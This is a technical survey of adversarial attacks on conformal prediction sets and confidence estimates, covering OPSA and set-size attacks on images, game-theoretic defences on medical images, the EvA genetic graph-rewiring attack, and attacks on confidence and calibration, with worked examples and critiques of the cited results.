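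Bao and colleagues also trained networks against OPSA. They split each training batch in two, computed a threshold on one part, attacked the other, and adjusted the network to keep true labels above the threshold and wrong labels below it. (The total loss as printed adds the term for true and wrong labels, but it should subtract that term.) On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average set under OPSA to 3.11 labels, compared with 4.02 for TRADES. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were almost equal under OPSA (32.07 labels compared with 32.30 for TRADES), and under 10-step PGD the OPSA-trained network produced larger sets than TRADES (33.85 labels compared with 32.05). PGD also produced larger sets than OPSA on the OPSA-trained CIFAR networks, so a defender who evaluated them only with OPSA would underestimate how much an attack can enlarge the sets.

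The accuracy figures for these networks need checking before use. The OPSA-trained network has identical accuracies, to two decimals, on CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, and seven of those nine values appear again for the BETA-trained CIFAR-10 network. This must be a copying error. The set sizes come from separate tables without such duplicates.

### How large a set can get under a fixed threshold

Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images in all their tests of OPSA, so we can only infer how the attack would affect a system calibrated on clean images. When the threshold is fixed, the score limits how many labels a set can hold.

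Under LAC with ordinary probabilities, which sum to one, a set can hold at most 1/t labels, where t = 1 − q̂ is the probability a label must reach to be included. In the fox example at α = 0.2, t was 0.55, so no perturbation could have produced a set with two labels. The same is true of any network accurate and confident enough to give the true label more than half the probability on enough calibration images to meet the coverage target. An attacker can still replace the label or empty the set. A set can include all 100 CIFAR-100 labels only if t is at or below 0.01.

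This limit doesn't apply to the sets as Bao and colleagues define them, because logits don't have to sum to one. An attacker could in principle raise every logit above a fixed threshold.

APS allows much larger sets. With K labels ranked by probability, the top r labels hold at least r/K of the total, so the label in position r scores at least (r − 1 + u)/K, where u is the random number APS uses in its score. The set includes only labels that score at most q̂, so r can be at most q̂·K + 1 − u. Averaged over u, the limit is q̂·K labels, and nearly equal probabilities reach it. At q̂ = 0.95, that means 95 of 100 labels or 950 of 1,000. An attacker who wants large APS sets therefore has to flatten the probabilities, and can do so without knowing the threshold or the true label.

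Networks with a provable bound on the score give the defender a tighter limit on set size. No attack within the budget can enlarge the set beyond the conservative set of Massena and colleagues. A real attack may fall well short of this limit, because adding different labels to the set may require different perturbations, and the attacker can submit only one.

### Would OPSA enlarge the set or expel the true label?

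Under LAC with clean calibration, OPSA should mostly act as a coverage attack. It tries to increase the number of labels that outscore the true one. If r labels do, the true label's probability is below 1/(r + 1). Three such labels push it below 0.25, which removes the true label from the set when t = 0.30.

The size of what remains depends on t. For the two outcomes compared earlier, the sets would be:

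| Probability a label needs | Concentrated outcome | Spread outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | the strong rival | empty |
| 0.10 | the strong rival | nine wrong labels |
| 0.04 | the strong rival | all ten labels |

The loosest threshold is the only one at which the spread outcome produces a large set that still contains the true label. At 0.10, the attacker causes both kinds of harm, because the set has nine labels and all of them are wrong.

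If the attack flattens the predicted probabilities and leaves the true label ranked last, that label's APS score is (K − 1 + u)/K. With 100 labels and q̂ = 0.95, the score always exceeds the threshold, so the set contains about 95 labels but omits the true one. With ten labels and the same threshold, the true label is omitted half the time.

An illustrative example in the paper's appendix shows the same effect, though Bao and colleagues read it differently. It has four labels, whose logits depend on a single input x:

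| Input | True label: 5 − x | Label 2: 3 + x | Label 3: 2 + 0.5x | Label 4: 1 − 0.2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 (clean) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| x = 2.5 (attacked) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 |

The paper describes the attack as enlarging the set from the true label and label 2 to the true label, label 2 and label 3. No floor gives the first set, because the true label and label 3 have the same logit on the clean input. With a floor of 2.8, the clean set contains these three labels, and the attack removes the true one. With a floor of 3.1, the attack enlarges the set from label 2 alone to labels 2 and 3, but neither set contains the true label.

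An attacker who wants large sets under a fixed threshold should return to the soft set size and set τ to the defender's actual floor, using probabilities instead of logits if the defender uses LAC. This version needs q̂ but not the true label, whereas OPSA needs the true label but not q̂. To keep the true label in the set, the attacker would have to add a penalty for pushing its score below the floor. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on images since OPSA, but attacks that enlarge conformal sets exist for graphs.

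### An attacker who chooses among attacks

Four of OPSA's five designers had earlier studied a zero-sum game with set size as the payoff. In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024), an attacker chooses from a list of standard attacks to make the average set as large as possible, while a defender chooses a network to make it as small as possible.

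The attacker has five options: FGSM, PGD, SPSA (which estimates gradients from the network's outputs on randomly altered inputs), the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction), and no attack. The defender has six: an undefended network, three networks trained against FGSM, PGD and SPSA, and two combinations that take the highest or the lowest output for each label across networks. For each network, the defender computes the threshold required for each of the attacker's five options and keeps the loosest. This preserves coverage against the listed attacks but not others.

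The images come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Luo and colleagues used colon tissue in nine classes, abdominal CT scans in eleven and kidney cells in eight. They measured average set sizes for every pairing on a separate quarter of the held-out images. They then used software to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching alone. The table gives most of the payoffs for colon tissue with APS. It omits SPSA because SPSA was not the worst attack for any of these networks.

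| Defender's network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.98 | 7.63 | 6.71 | 7.93 | 7.98 |
| Trained on FGSM | 2.22 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| Trained on PGD | 2.10 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Trained on SPSA | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| Highest outputs | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.74 | 2.89 |
| Lowest outputs | 2.07 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

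The defender's best choice is the SPSA-trained network, with a worst case of 2.85 labels, and the attacker's best reply is FGSM. Neither side gains by switching, so this pairing is the equilibrium. The same pairing gave 2.87 labels on the test images. The choice of attack makes little difference against the SPSA-trained network, with the four attacks ranging only from 2.62 to 2.85 labels. Leaving the network undefended would add about five labels.

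In most cases the equilibrium was a single network, as here. The exception was colon tissue with the smoothed scores of Gendler and colleagues. The published payoffs imply that the defender should use the undefended network about 61% of the time and the PGD-trained one otherwise, which gives sets averaging 7.0 of the nine labels. The attacker should leave the image unchanged 87% of the time. Mixing reduces the average set size by only 0.05 labels compared with always using the undefended network, and the sets are too large to be useful with either strategy.

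On the kidney images with APS, the undefended network has the smallest worst-case set size, at 5.92 of eight labels. A worst-case game doesn't account for how often attacks occur, so a defender who followed this advice would choose that network even though it gives users with clean images 4.45 labels on average, compared with 2.67 for the FGSM-trained network.

Each network keeps the same threshold under every attack, so these experiments also show how standard attacks change set size at a fixed threshold. The result depends on the data. On the undefended CT network with APS, FGSM enlarged the average set from 5.01 to 9.58 of eleven labels. On the undefended colon network, PGD shrank it from 8.05 to 6.77 of nine, and coverage fell from 100% to 89.6%. PGD probably shrinks APS sets by concentrating probability on one wrong label. These thresholds are much looser than those computed on clean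 images, which gave the same two networks average sets of 1.27 and 2.19 labels on clean test images.

The game favours the defender in two ways. None of the listed attacks is designed to increase set size, so the payoffs may understate what an attacker with that goal could do. The algorithm as written also computes every perturbation against the undefended network, so the hardened networks are tested only on transferred attacks, not on attacks made for them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they restrict both sides to a short list of options.

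### What a large set costs

A set is useful to the extent that it rules labels out. On the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, the average set grows from 2.00 of the ten labels on clean images to 7.29 under OPSA, which rules out fewer than three. A set of that size chosen at random would contain the true label 73% of the time, so much of the 90% coverage now comes from the size of the set rather than the network's predictions. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists this loss of utility as a way to attack conformal prediction, separate from the loss of coverage. Luo and colleagues consider very large sets to have no practical value for decisions based on medical images.

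A user who receives nine labels out of ten can see that the prediction is too broad to be useful, whereas a single wrong label gives no warning. But the user still cannot tell whether an attacker or a difficult image caused the large set.

A size attack also takes up reviewers' time when people check uncertain cases. Suppose a system handles 1,000 images a day, acts on its own when the set has one label, and sends everything else to a specialist. If 5% of clean images need review, the specialist sees 50 a day. An attacker who controls 100 of the images and adds one label to each of their sets raises that number to 145, while the average set size rises by only 0.1. The share of sets with more than one label therefore measures the harm here better than the average size that these experiments report. Under LAC with t above 0.5, the attacker cannot add a second label, but can still force a review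 by emptying the set if the system also sends empty sets to the specialist. No experiment appears to have measured how much extra review work such attacks cause.

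## Rewiring a graph to break coverage or enlarge sets

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) attacks conformal sets by rewiring a graph to lower coverage or enlarge the sets. All the nodes under attack share one budget of edge changes. Because nodes are connected, a single false link can change the scores of a dozen of them, including nodes that the defender uses for calibration. Altering an image, by contrast, leaves the scores of other images unchanged, because the classifier receives them one at a time.

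### How one edge changes many predictions

In node classification, a model predicts the labels of a graph's nodes from their features and the edges between them. CoraML, a common benchmark, has 2,810 machine learning papers as nodes and 7,981 citation links as edges. Each paper's label is one of seven subfields, and its features record which of 1,433 words it uses.

A graph neural network (GNN) combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, then applies a learned transformation. After two layers, a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. A new edge between nodes u and v therefore carries v's features to u and u's neighbours, and u's features to v and v's neighbours. Papers in CoraML have 5.7 neighbours on average, so flipping one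 edge changes about 13 predictions.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the network scores a paper's true label by averaging the support for it in the paper and its neighbours. A paper with support of 0.7 and two neighbours with 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.80. One false link to a paper with no support for that label lowers the score to 0.60. If the paper had ten neighbours and the same average, the false link would lower it only to 0.73. Nodes with few neighbours are therefore the easiest to attack, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that most edge changes went to them.

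### When conformal sets are valid on a graph

The coverage theorem requires only exchangeability, which linked nodes can satisfy even though they are not independent. Once the graph and the trained network are fixed, each node has a fixed score for its true label. The defender can therefore satisfy the requirement, here called node exchangeability, by drawing the calibration nodes at random from the nodes whose labels were not used to train the network.

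The argument for coverage is simplest in the transductive setting, where the whole graph, apart from the hidden labels, is available during training. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions for valid coverage in that setting and leaves the inductive setting, where new nodes arrive after training, to future work. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) addresses the inductive setting. New nodes send messages to the calibration nodes and shift their scores, so a threshold computed earlier is no longer valid. The defender has to recompute the calibration scores on the enlarged graph.

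Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack the inductive setting, because a transductive network can look perfectly robust just by memorising the clean graph. They train on one part of the graph and attack test nodes that arrive later. They report putting 10% of nodes in each of the training, validation and test sets and leaving "the remaining 60%" unlabelled, but these figures add up to only 90%. The defender obtains labels for a random subset of the unlabelled nodes and calibrates on them.

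Recomputing the scores lets the attacker influence the threshold. In the fox example, nine calibration scores gave q̂ = 0.45 at α = 0.2. Suppose those scores belonged to nodes, and new links to papers of the same class lowered the eighth score from 0.45 to 0.25. Then q̂ would fall to 0.30, the new eighth smallest score. Every test node whose true label scored between 0.30 and 0.45 would lose coverage, even if its own score had not changed. A false link that made a calibration node's score worse could instead raise q̂ and let more true labels in. With hundreds of calibration nodes, each one moves the threshold very little.

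This differs from clean calibration because the attack changes some calibration scores as a side effect, and from attacked calibration because the defender has not chosen to calibrate on attacked data. Freezing the threshold before the test nodes arrive would avoid the side effect, but the defender would lose the coverage guarantee even on a clean graph.

### A genetic search over edges

Gradient-based attacks treat every possible edge as a number between 0 and 1, which the attacker must later convert to either 0 or 1. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but the attacker must flip a whole edge. The gradient also measures each edge's effect separately. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found cases on CoraML where flipping either of two edges alone would help the attacker, but flipping both would hinder the attack.

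EvA uses a genetic algorithm, which needs only the network's outputs. It numbers every pair of nodes (3,946,645 on CoraML) and represents a candidate attack as a list of pair numbers to flip. Flipping a pair removes its edge if it has one and adds one otherwise.

1. Create 1,024 random candidates, using only pairs that include at least one attacked node.
2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the network and compute the candidate's fitness, which for the basic attack is the accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower is better for the attacker.
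3. Choose parents by tournament: draw two candidates at random and keep the fitter one.
4. Cross two parents by cutting both lists at 30 random places and joining alternate pieces into a new list.
5. Mutate the new list by replacing each entry, with a probability of 1%, with another pair that includes an attacked node.
6. Keep the best candidates along with the new ones, and repeat from step 2 for 500 rounds.

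The perturbation budget ε is a share of the edges that touch attacked nodes. With 281 test nodes, CoraML has about 1,500 such edges, so ε = 5% allows roughly 76 flips. Each candidate is a list of 76 numbers, so crossover and mutation cannot exceed the budget. Only 0.2% of node pairs have an edge, so nearly all randomly chosen flips add one.

Restricting mutation to node pairs that include an attacked node reduces the search on CoraML from 3.9 million pairs to about 750,000. A further refinement is to stop targeting nodes that the network already misclassifies, though they can still serve as the other end of an edge. A coverage attack could likewise skip nodes whose prediction sets already exclude the true label.

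### Coverage itself as the fitness

To attack coverage, Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace accuracy in step 2 with coverage on the attacked nodes. For each candidate graph, they compute the threshold from the true-label scores of all the unlabelled nodes and then measure coverage. They use all the unlabelled nodes because the attacker does not know which ones the defender will use for calibration, and a random subset should give nearly the same threshold.

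A genetic search doesn't need the smooth substitute for coverage used in attacks on images, so its fitness function is coverage itself. With 281 nodes, each true label removed from its prediction set lowers coverage by 0.36 percentage points. A candidate that moves ten true labels close to the threshold but leaves them in their sets gets the same fitness as one that has no effect. When many nodes are attacked, some labels are always close to the threshold, and the search can progress by removing a few at a time.

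Coverage on a single node is either 0 or 1, so it can't guide the search until an attack happens to succeed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues make this point about accuracy, and for single-node attacks they switch to the tanh-margin loss, which measures how far the true label is ahead of the most likely wrong label and levels off when the gap is large. For a coverage attack on one node, the obvious equivalent is the distance between the true label's score and q̂.

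The search minimises its fitness function, so the size attack uses the negative of the average set size. This measure is finer because, with seven labels and 281 nodes, there are 1,967 node-label pairs that can each enter or leave a prediction set. The attacker needs the true labels of the calibration nodes to compute the threshold, but not those of the attacked nodes.

### Why a shared budget makes the loss matter more

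PGD on the cross-entropy loss was already a good coverage attack for separate images and the LAC score. Each image had its own budget, so pushing one true label's probability far below the threshold didn't weaken the attack on the others. On a graph, the nodes share a budget of edge flips, so using a flip on one node leaves fewer for the rest.

Suppose the defender uses LAC with q̂ = 0.70, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The attacker has one flip left to use on one of three nodes. The network already misclassifies two of them, A and B.

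| Node | True label's probability, before | After | Rise in cross-entropy | Newly misclassified? | Coverage newly lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.30 | no | no |
| B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.34 | no | yes |
| C | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.18 | yes | no |

An attacker who maximises total cross-entropy would choose A and gain nothing. One who minimises accuracy would choose C, whose true label stays in the set. Only an attacker who targets coverage would choose B.

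Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the effect of the first of these mistakes. An earlier genetic attack by Dai and colleagues used cross-entropy (negative log-likelihood) as its fitness function. With a 5% budget, it lowered a GCN's accuracy on CoraML from 81.1% to only 78.9%. Using accuracy as the fitness function instead, with no other change, lowered it to 54.0%. Improving only the mutation lowered it to 72.5%, and making both changes lowered it to 53.0%, so the choice of loss accounted for most of the attack's strength.

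They made no such comparison for coverage. The table suggests that minimising accuracy would be a poor substitute for minimising coverage when the threshold is loose, since many misclassified nodes would still have their true label in the prediction set.

### What the experiments measured

The conformal experiments cover one dataset, CoraML, and two versions of the GCN, with and without adversarial training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues plot coverage and set size for budgets from 1% to 20%. They report that coverage drops quickly for the plain GCN as the budget grows, and more slowly after adversarial training. The size attack enlarges the sets of both networks. Judging by the scales of the plots, even with the largest budget, coverage stays above 40% and the average set contains fewer than four of the seven labels.

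The results are much less detailed than those for images. The text doesn't give exact coverage, set sizes or the nominal coverage level. The experiments also include no gradient-based attack on coverage, so they show that a genetic search can break conformal sets, but not that it works better than a gradient attack with a suitable soft objective.

The paper's best-known figure, from the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, is an additional accuracy drop of about 11% on average compared with the best previous attack. In most tests, the best previous attack was PRBCD, a gradient-based method that updates a random block of possible edges at a time. The table gives the accuracy of a plain GCN on CoraML, which was 81.1% before the attack. In the last column, no node may gain more than half its original number of edges.

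| Budget | PRBCD | EvA | EvA with a limit per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 60.2% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 56.1% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 52.9% |

With a 5% budget, EvA makes about 76 edge flips and changes the predictions for 28% of the 281 test nodes, or about 79, from correct to wrong. This is roughly one node per flip. Coverage could fall by more or less than accuracy, depending on how much probability a label needs to meet the threshold.

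The limit per node has the most effect at larger budgets, where EvA would otherwise attach many edges to the same nodes. At a 20% budget, it restores 17.5 points of accuracy. The limit makes the attack harder to spot and should also weaken the coverage attack, though Akhondzadeh and colleagues report no coverage figures under the limit.

A defender can also avoid the attack entirely by ignoring the edges. If an ordinary neural network classifies each paper using only that paper's words, rewiring the graph changes no scores, so the conformal sets keep their coverage. Without an attack, such a network is usually less accurate than a GNN and needs larger sets. But with a budget of around 5%, EvA made many of the tested GNNs, including some designed to be robust, less accurate than a network that ignores the edges.

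### Changing features instead of edges

An attacker might also change a node's features, for example by adding or deleting words in a paper. In 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues proved a bound on the damage from such changes, but they did not measure any attack on a graph in their main experiments.

Their defence smooths the score as on images, but the noise deletes each present word with probability p₁ and adds each absent word with probability p₀. Because nearly all words are absent, p₀ has to be small, or the false words would far outnumber the real ones.

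To see what such a defence can guarantee, suppose p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.01, the values Akhondzadeh and colleagues use in a related test on features. Suppose also that the true label's average nonconformity score is 0.30 and the attacker deletes one word.

- Before the attack, the word is missing from 60% of the noisy copies. Afterwards it is missing from 99% of them.
- In the worst case, the whole average comes from copies without the word. These then score 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 on average, and the others score 0.
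- After the attack the average is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and no score function with values between 0 and 1 and the same starting average can end up higher.

Adding a word makes it appear in 40% of the noisy copies instead of 1%, and by the same reasoning the score can rise to at most 0.58. The number of changes affects the bound even more. Two deletions can raise the score to 0.82 and three to 0.98, where the bound hardly restricts the attacker.

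This calculation uses only the average score. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared a bound of this kind with their own tighter one on Cora-ML, using a GCN, 100 to 150 calibration nodes, and 2,480 test nodes. The tighter bound gave smaller sets at every budget, and its advantage grew with the number of changed features. We can't infer from these set sizes how large an undefended GNN's sets would get under attack, or how much coverage it would lose.

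Message passing also complicates the guarantee for altered test inputs, which assumes a threshold from clean calibration data. If the defender recomputes scores on the altered graph, a deleted word can change the scores of neighbouring calibration nodes as well. Zargarbashi and colleagues also derive a guarantee for altered calibration data and show how to combine the two, as this situation requires.

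### Was this the first structural attack?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues believe their attack is the only one that breaks conformal sets for inductive GNNs by changing the graph's structure, and that nobody had attacked set size on graphs before. The 2024 work on features mentioned enlarging sets as a possible goal for an attacker, but its guarantee did not cover such attacks.

An earlier paper that combines the two subjects, *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2023), has the opposite purpose of using conformal methods to detect attacked graphs. The nearest later work, *The Confidence Trap* (2026), attacks a GCN by changing edges, but it aims to make the network's confidence misleading and does not target conformal sets. The claim therefore appears to stand, at least in its narrow form.

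Some conformal methods designed for graphs have not been tested against rewiring attacks. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks*, Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski mix each node's score with its neighbours' scores, because linked nodes often share a label. This can make the sets smaller on a clean graph, but a false edge would affect a node's score twice, through the network and through the mixing. It is not known whether the mixing strengthens the attack or dilutes its effect until it is negligible.

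### What the attacker would need

The coverage attack assumes an attacker who knows more than the defender. The search uses the true labels of all the attacked and unlabelled nodes, about 70% of the graph, while the defender has labels for only some of the unlabelled ones. An attacker without these labels could instead use the network's predictions on the clean graph, which are right for about 81% of test nodes on CoraML. The attack would then target the wrong label for nearly one node in five, and its threshold estimate would be inaccurate. No experiment measures how much coverage such an attacker could still remove.

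The attacker also must be able to edit edges anywhere among the attacked nodes. In a citation network, researchers choose the references in their own papers but cannot change those in other people's papers. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness* describes a similar limit in online shopping, where a fraudulent user can create links by buying or rating products but cannot change other users' attributes. The attacker in *The Confidence Trap* represents a fraudster in a network of bank transactions and may change only edges attached to the target node.

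Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested a more realistic setting, again measuring only accuracy. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation graph, the attacker controls 1,000 randomly chosen nodes and tries to affect 1,500 others. They compare this to buying 1,000 accounts on a social network. With a 1% budget, accuracy on the targets was 59.3% under EvA and 64.9% under PRBCD. With a 5% budget, the two attacks were almost equal, at 53.9% and 54.7%. A natural next step would be to measure coverage under the same restriction, since an attacker with a fixed set of accounts has less control over which calibration scores change.

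An EvA search with 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds evaluates about half a million versions of the graph. EvA does not need the network's weights, but nobody could submit that many graphs to a working system unnoticed, so in practice the attacker would need a copy of the network or a substitute similar enough for the attack to transfer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this many evaluations may be unrealistic in some settings.

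## Corrupting a model's confidence while leaving its predictions unchanged

People often use a network's confidence to decide which of its answers to accept and which to send to an expert. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which makes a network less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones without changing any answer. A conformal predictor builds its sets from the probabilities that ACE distorts, so the attack can damage those sets too.

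### One step and a check on the label

Let ŷ be the network's predicted label for image x, and let κ(x) be its confidence in ŷ, usually the softmax probability. ACE works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of κ with respect to the pixels and take its sign.
2. If ŷ is correct, move every pixel value by ε against the gradient, which lowers the confidence. If ŷ is wrong, move along the gradient, which raises it.
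3. Ask the target network to classify the new image. If the label is still ŷ, return the image.
4. Otherwise halve ε and try again from x. If 15 attempts all change the label, return the original image.

The attack is FGSM with confidence in place of the loss, plus a check that the prediction hasn't changed. The check runs on the target network itself, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

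In the white-box version, the attacker computes the gradient from the target model. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the target's predicted labels and computes the gradient from a substitute, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks.

The attacker needs the true label to choose the direction of the step. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a second accurate model could supply it. They also describe an attacker who doesn't care whether the predictions are correct. An attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender may only need to raise the model's confidence in every loan approval and lower it in every refusal.

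### The risk-coverage curve

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The risk-coverage curve shows its error rate on the inputs it answers (the selective risk) at every possible threshold. "Coverage" in this literature means the share of inputs answered. This section calls that share the answer rate to avoid confusion with conformal coverage, which is how often a conformal set contains the true label.

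A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of about 5% when it answered every image and about 0.5% when it answered only the 80% it was most confident about. The attack is meant to remove this gain. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly and has the least confidence in the two it gets wrong. If it answers only the eight it is most confident about, it makes no errors. Now suppose an attack leaves the predictions unchanged but gives the two wrong ones the highest confidence. The network's error rate is then 100% if it answers only its top two images and 25% if it answers its top eight. The error rate over all ten stays at 20%.

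The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all answer rates. A confidence score that ranks images at random gives an area equal to the network's error rate, e. The worst possible score ranks every error above every correct prediction and gives an area of e(1 − ln e).

### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The table gives the average selective risk with softmax confidence. The last column shows the value of the formula above at each network's error rate.

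| Network | Error rate | Clean | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 36.0% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
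| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% | 36.2% | 57.2% | 61.7% |

With the larger budget in each setting, confidence was a worse guide than a random ranking on all five networks. The white-box attack on EfficientNet reversed the ranking almost completely. (The paper's introduction and a figure caption disagree about this case. The caption reports almost 100% errors among the 20% most confident predictions, and the area of 55.3% supports it.)

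ResNet50 did much worse than the others under the weaker black-box attack, probably because the substitute ensemble had the same architecture. A test on an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks supports this. At ε = 0.005, average selective risk rose from 6.4% to 18.2% when the substitute networks had other architectures, and to 27.9% when they were a separate set of ResNet50 networks.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Even with the larger white-box budget, the average change after the halving was only 0.5 to 0.7 steps. These white-box results therefore apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network. The black-box attack with ε = 0.05 changed pixel values by five to seven steps on average, which would remain after the image was saved.

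Other ways of estimating confidence also failed:

- **Deep ensembles** average the outputs of several separately trained networks. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, average selective risk was 17.7% for three ResNet50 networks and 13.4% for ten, compared with 26.9% for one. At 0.005 the advantage nearly vanished, with 53.3% and 51.1% compared with 55.5%.
- **MC-Dropout** switches off random parts of a network, repeats the prediction and measures the entropy of the averaged output. With 30 repetitions and a black-box budget of 0.05, average selective risk rose from 9.5% to 27.5% on MobileNetV2 and from 8.6% to 26.1% on VGG16, slightly less than with plain softmax.
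- **SelectiveNet** trains an extra output to decide whether to answer. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it only on CIFAR-10. With a VGG16 answering 77.8% of images, a white-box attack with ε = 0.005 raised its error rate on those images from 0.67% to 8.29%. With a ResNet18 answering 64.8%, the error rate rose from 0.12% to 7.96%.

The SelectiveNet figures come from attacks on the softmax probability, which did slightly more damage at this budget than attacks on the extra output. On MC-Dropout, attacking the softmax probability also did more damage than attacking the entropy in three of four comparisons at ε = 0.005. A defender therefore gains little by hiding which confidence measure the system uses.

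They conclude from tests of one adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 that adversarial training gave no significant protection. At the smaller white-box budget of 0.0005, the training did reduce average selective risk, from 29.2% to 14.5%. At 0.005, the risk was slightly higher with the training than without it.

### What this does to a conformal set

Under LAC with clean calibration, a label enters the set if its probability is at least t = 1 − q̂. The fox example had t = 0.30 for 90% coverage and t = 0.55 for 80%. In version B of that image, the network's prediction was still correct but less confident. Its set grew from {fox} to {fox, dog} at t = 0.30 and became empty at t = 0.55. The table shows a different fox image, which the network misclassifies as a dog, before and after an attack that makes the network more confident.

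| Image | p(fox) | p(dog) | p(cat) | Set at t = 0.30 | Set at t = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction, clean | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | {fox, dog} | {dog} |
| Wrong prediction, more confident | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.03 | {dog} | {dog} |

The attack never changes the top label, but at t = 0.30 it removes the true label from the prediction set. At t = 0.55, the true label was already missing from the set.

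The floor t determines which images can lose coverage. If t is above 0.5, only correctly classified images can lose it. If t is at or below 1/K, where K is the number of labels, only misclassified images can. For values of t in between, both can.

The ImageNet ResNet50 is right on 76% of images, so sets with 90% coverage must also contain the true label for some images it gets wrong, amounting to at least 14% of all images. If an attacker raised confidence enough to exclude the true label from all of these sets, coverage would drop to 76% with no change in accuracy. To lower coverage further, the attacker would also have to bring correct top labels below t.

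ACE isn't quite the right attack for lowering coverage without changing predictions. On a correct prediction, its step lowers the true label's probability, just as FGSM on the LAC score would. On a wrong prediction, it raises the wrong label's probability, but the increase may come from a third label instead of the true one. The true label is certain to leave the prediction set only once the wrong label's probability exceeds 1 − t. An attacker would do better to reduce the true label's probability on every image and keep ACE's check.

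Under APS, the attack can reduce coverage only on inputs the model misclassifies, because a correct top label becomes more likely to stay in the set as its probability falls.

Galil and El-Yaniv did not measure conformal sets, and the papers on later confidence attacks discussed below also report only other measures. The closest measurement comes from Gendler and colleagues' attack on a VGG-19, where at least a quarter of the attacked images had empty prediction sets even though the network still ranked the true label first. That attack was not designed to preserve predictions, and many predictions changed.

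A provably robust conformal method would also protect coverage against confidence attacks within its budget. On an ImageNet input, a perturbation with ε = 0.0005 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.19, within the budget of 0.25 used in 2022. At ε = 0.005, the norm can reach 1.94, well over that budget.

### Attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured the damage with a different measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They call a network calibrated if it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. This sense of calibration is separate from the calibration step that computes q̂.

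They tested four attacks, each of which had to preserve the predicted label:

- an underconfidence attack, which shrinks the gap between the top two labels
- an overconfidence attack, which raises the top label's probability
- a maximum miscalibration attack, which applies the first to correct predictions and the second to wrong ones, as ACE does
- a random confidence attack, which steers each image towards a randomly chosen confidence.

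The black-box versions use Square Attack and require only the network's output probabilities. On a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE from 0.052 to 0.606, with a median of about 42 queries per image. The underconfidence attack raised it to 0.540. The overconfidence attack raised it to only 0.124, because an accurate network leaves little room for excess confidence.

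Their results on German traffic signs allow an estimate of the effect on conformal sets. The ResNet classified 97.2% of clean images correctly, with an average confidence of 98.0%. At 90% coverage, LAC would leave out the true label on 10% of images. The network misclassified only 2.8%, so on at least 7.2% of images LAC would leave out a correct top label. With average confidence this high, t must then be at least about 0.7. The underconfidence attack stops when the probabilities of the top two labels are within 0.01 of each other, so both are below 0.51. Every image that reached this point would therefore get an empty set. Accuracy stayed at 97.2% under the attack, but average confidence fell to 59.1%, which suggests that many images came close to the stopping point.

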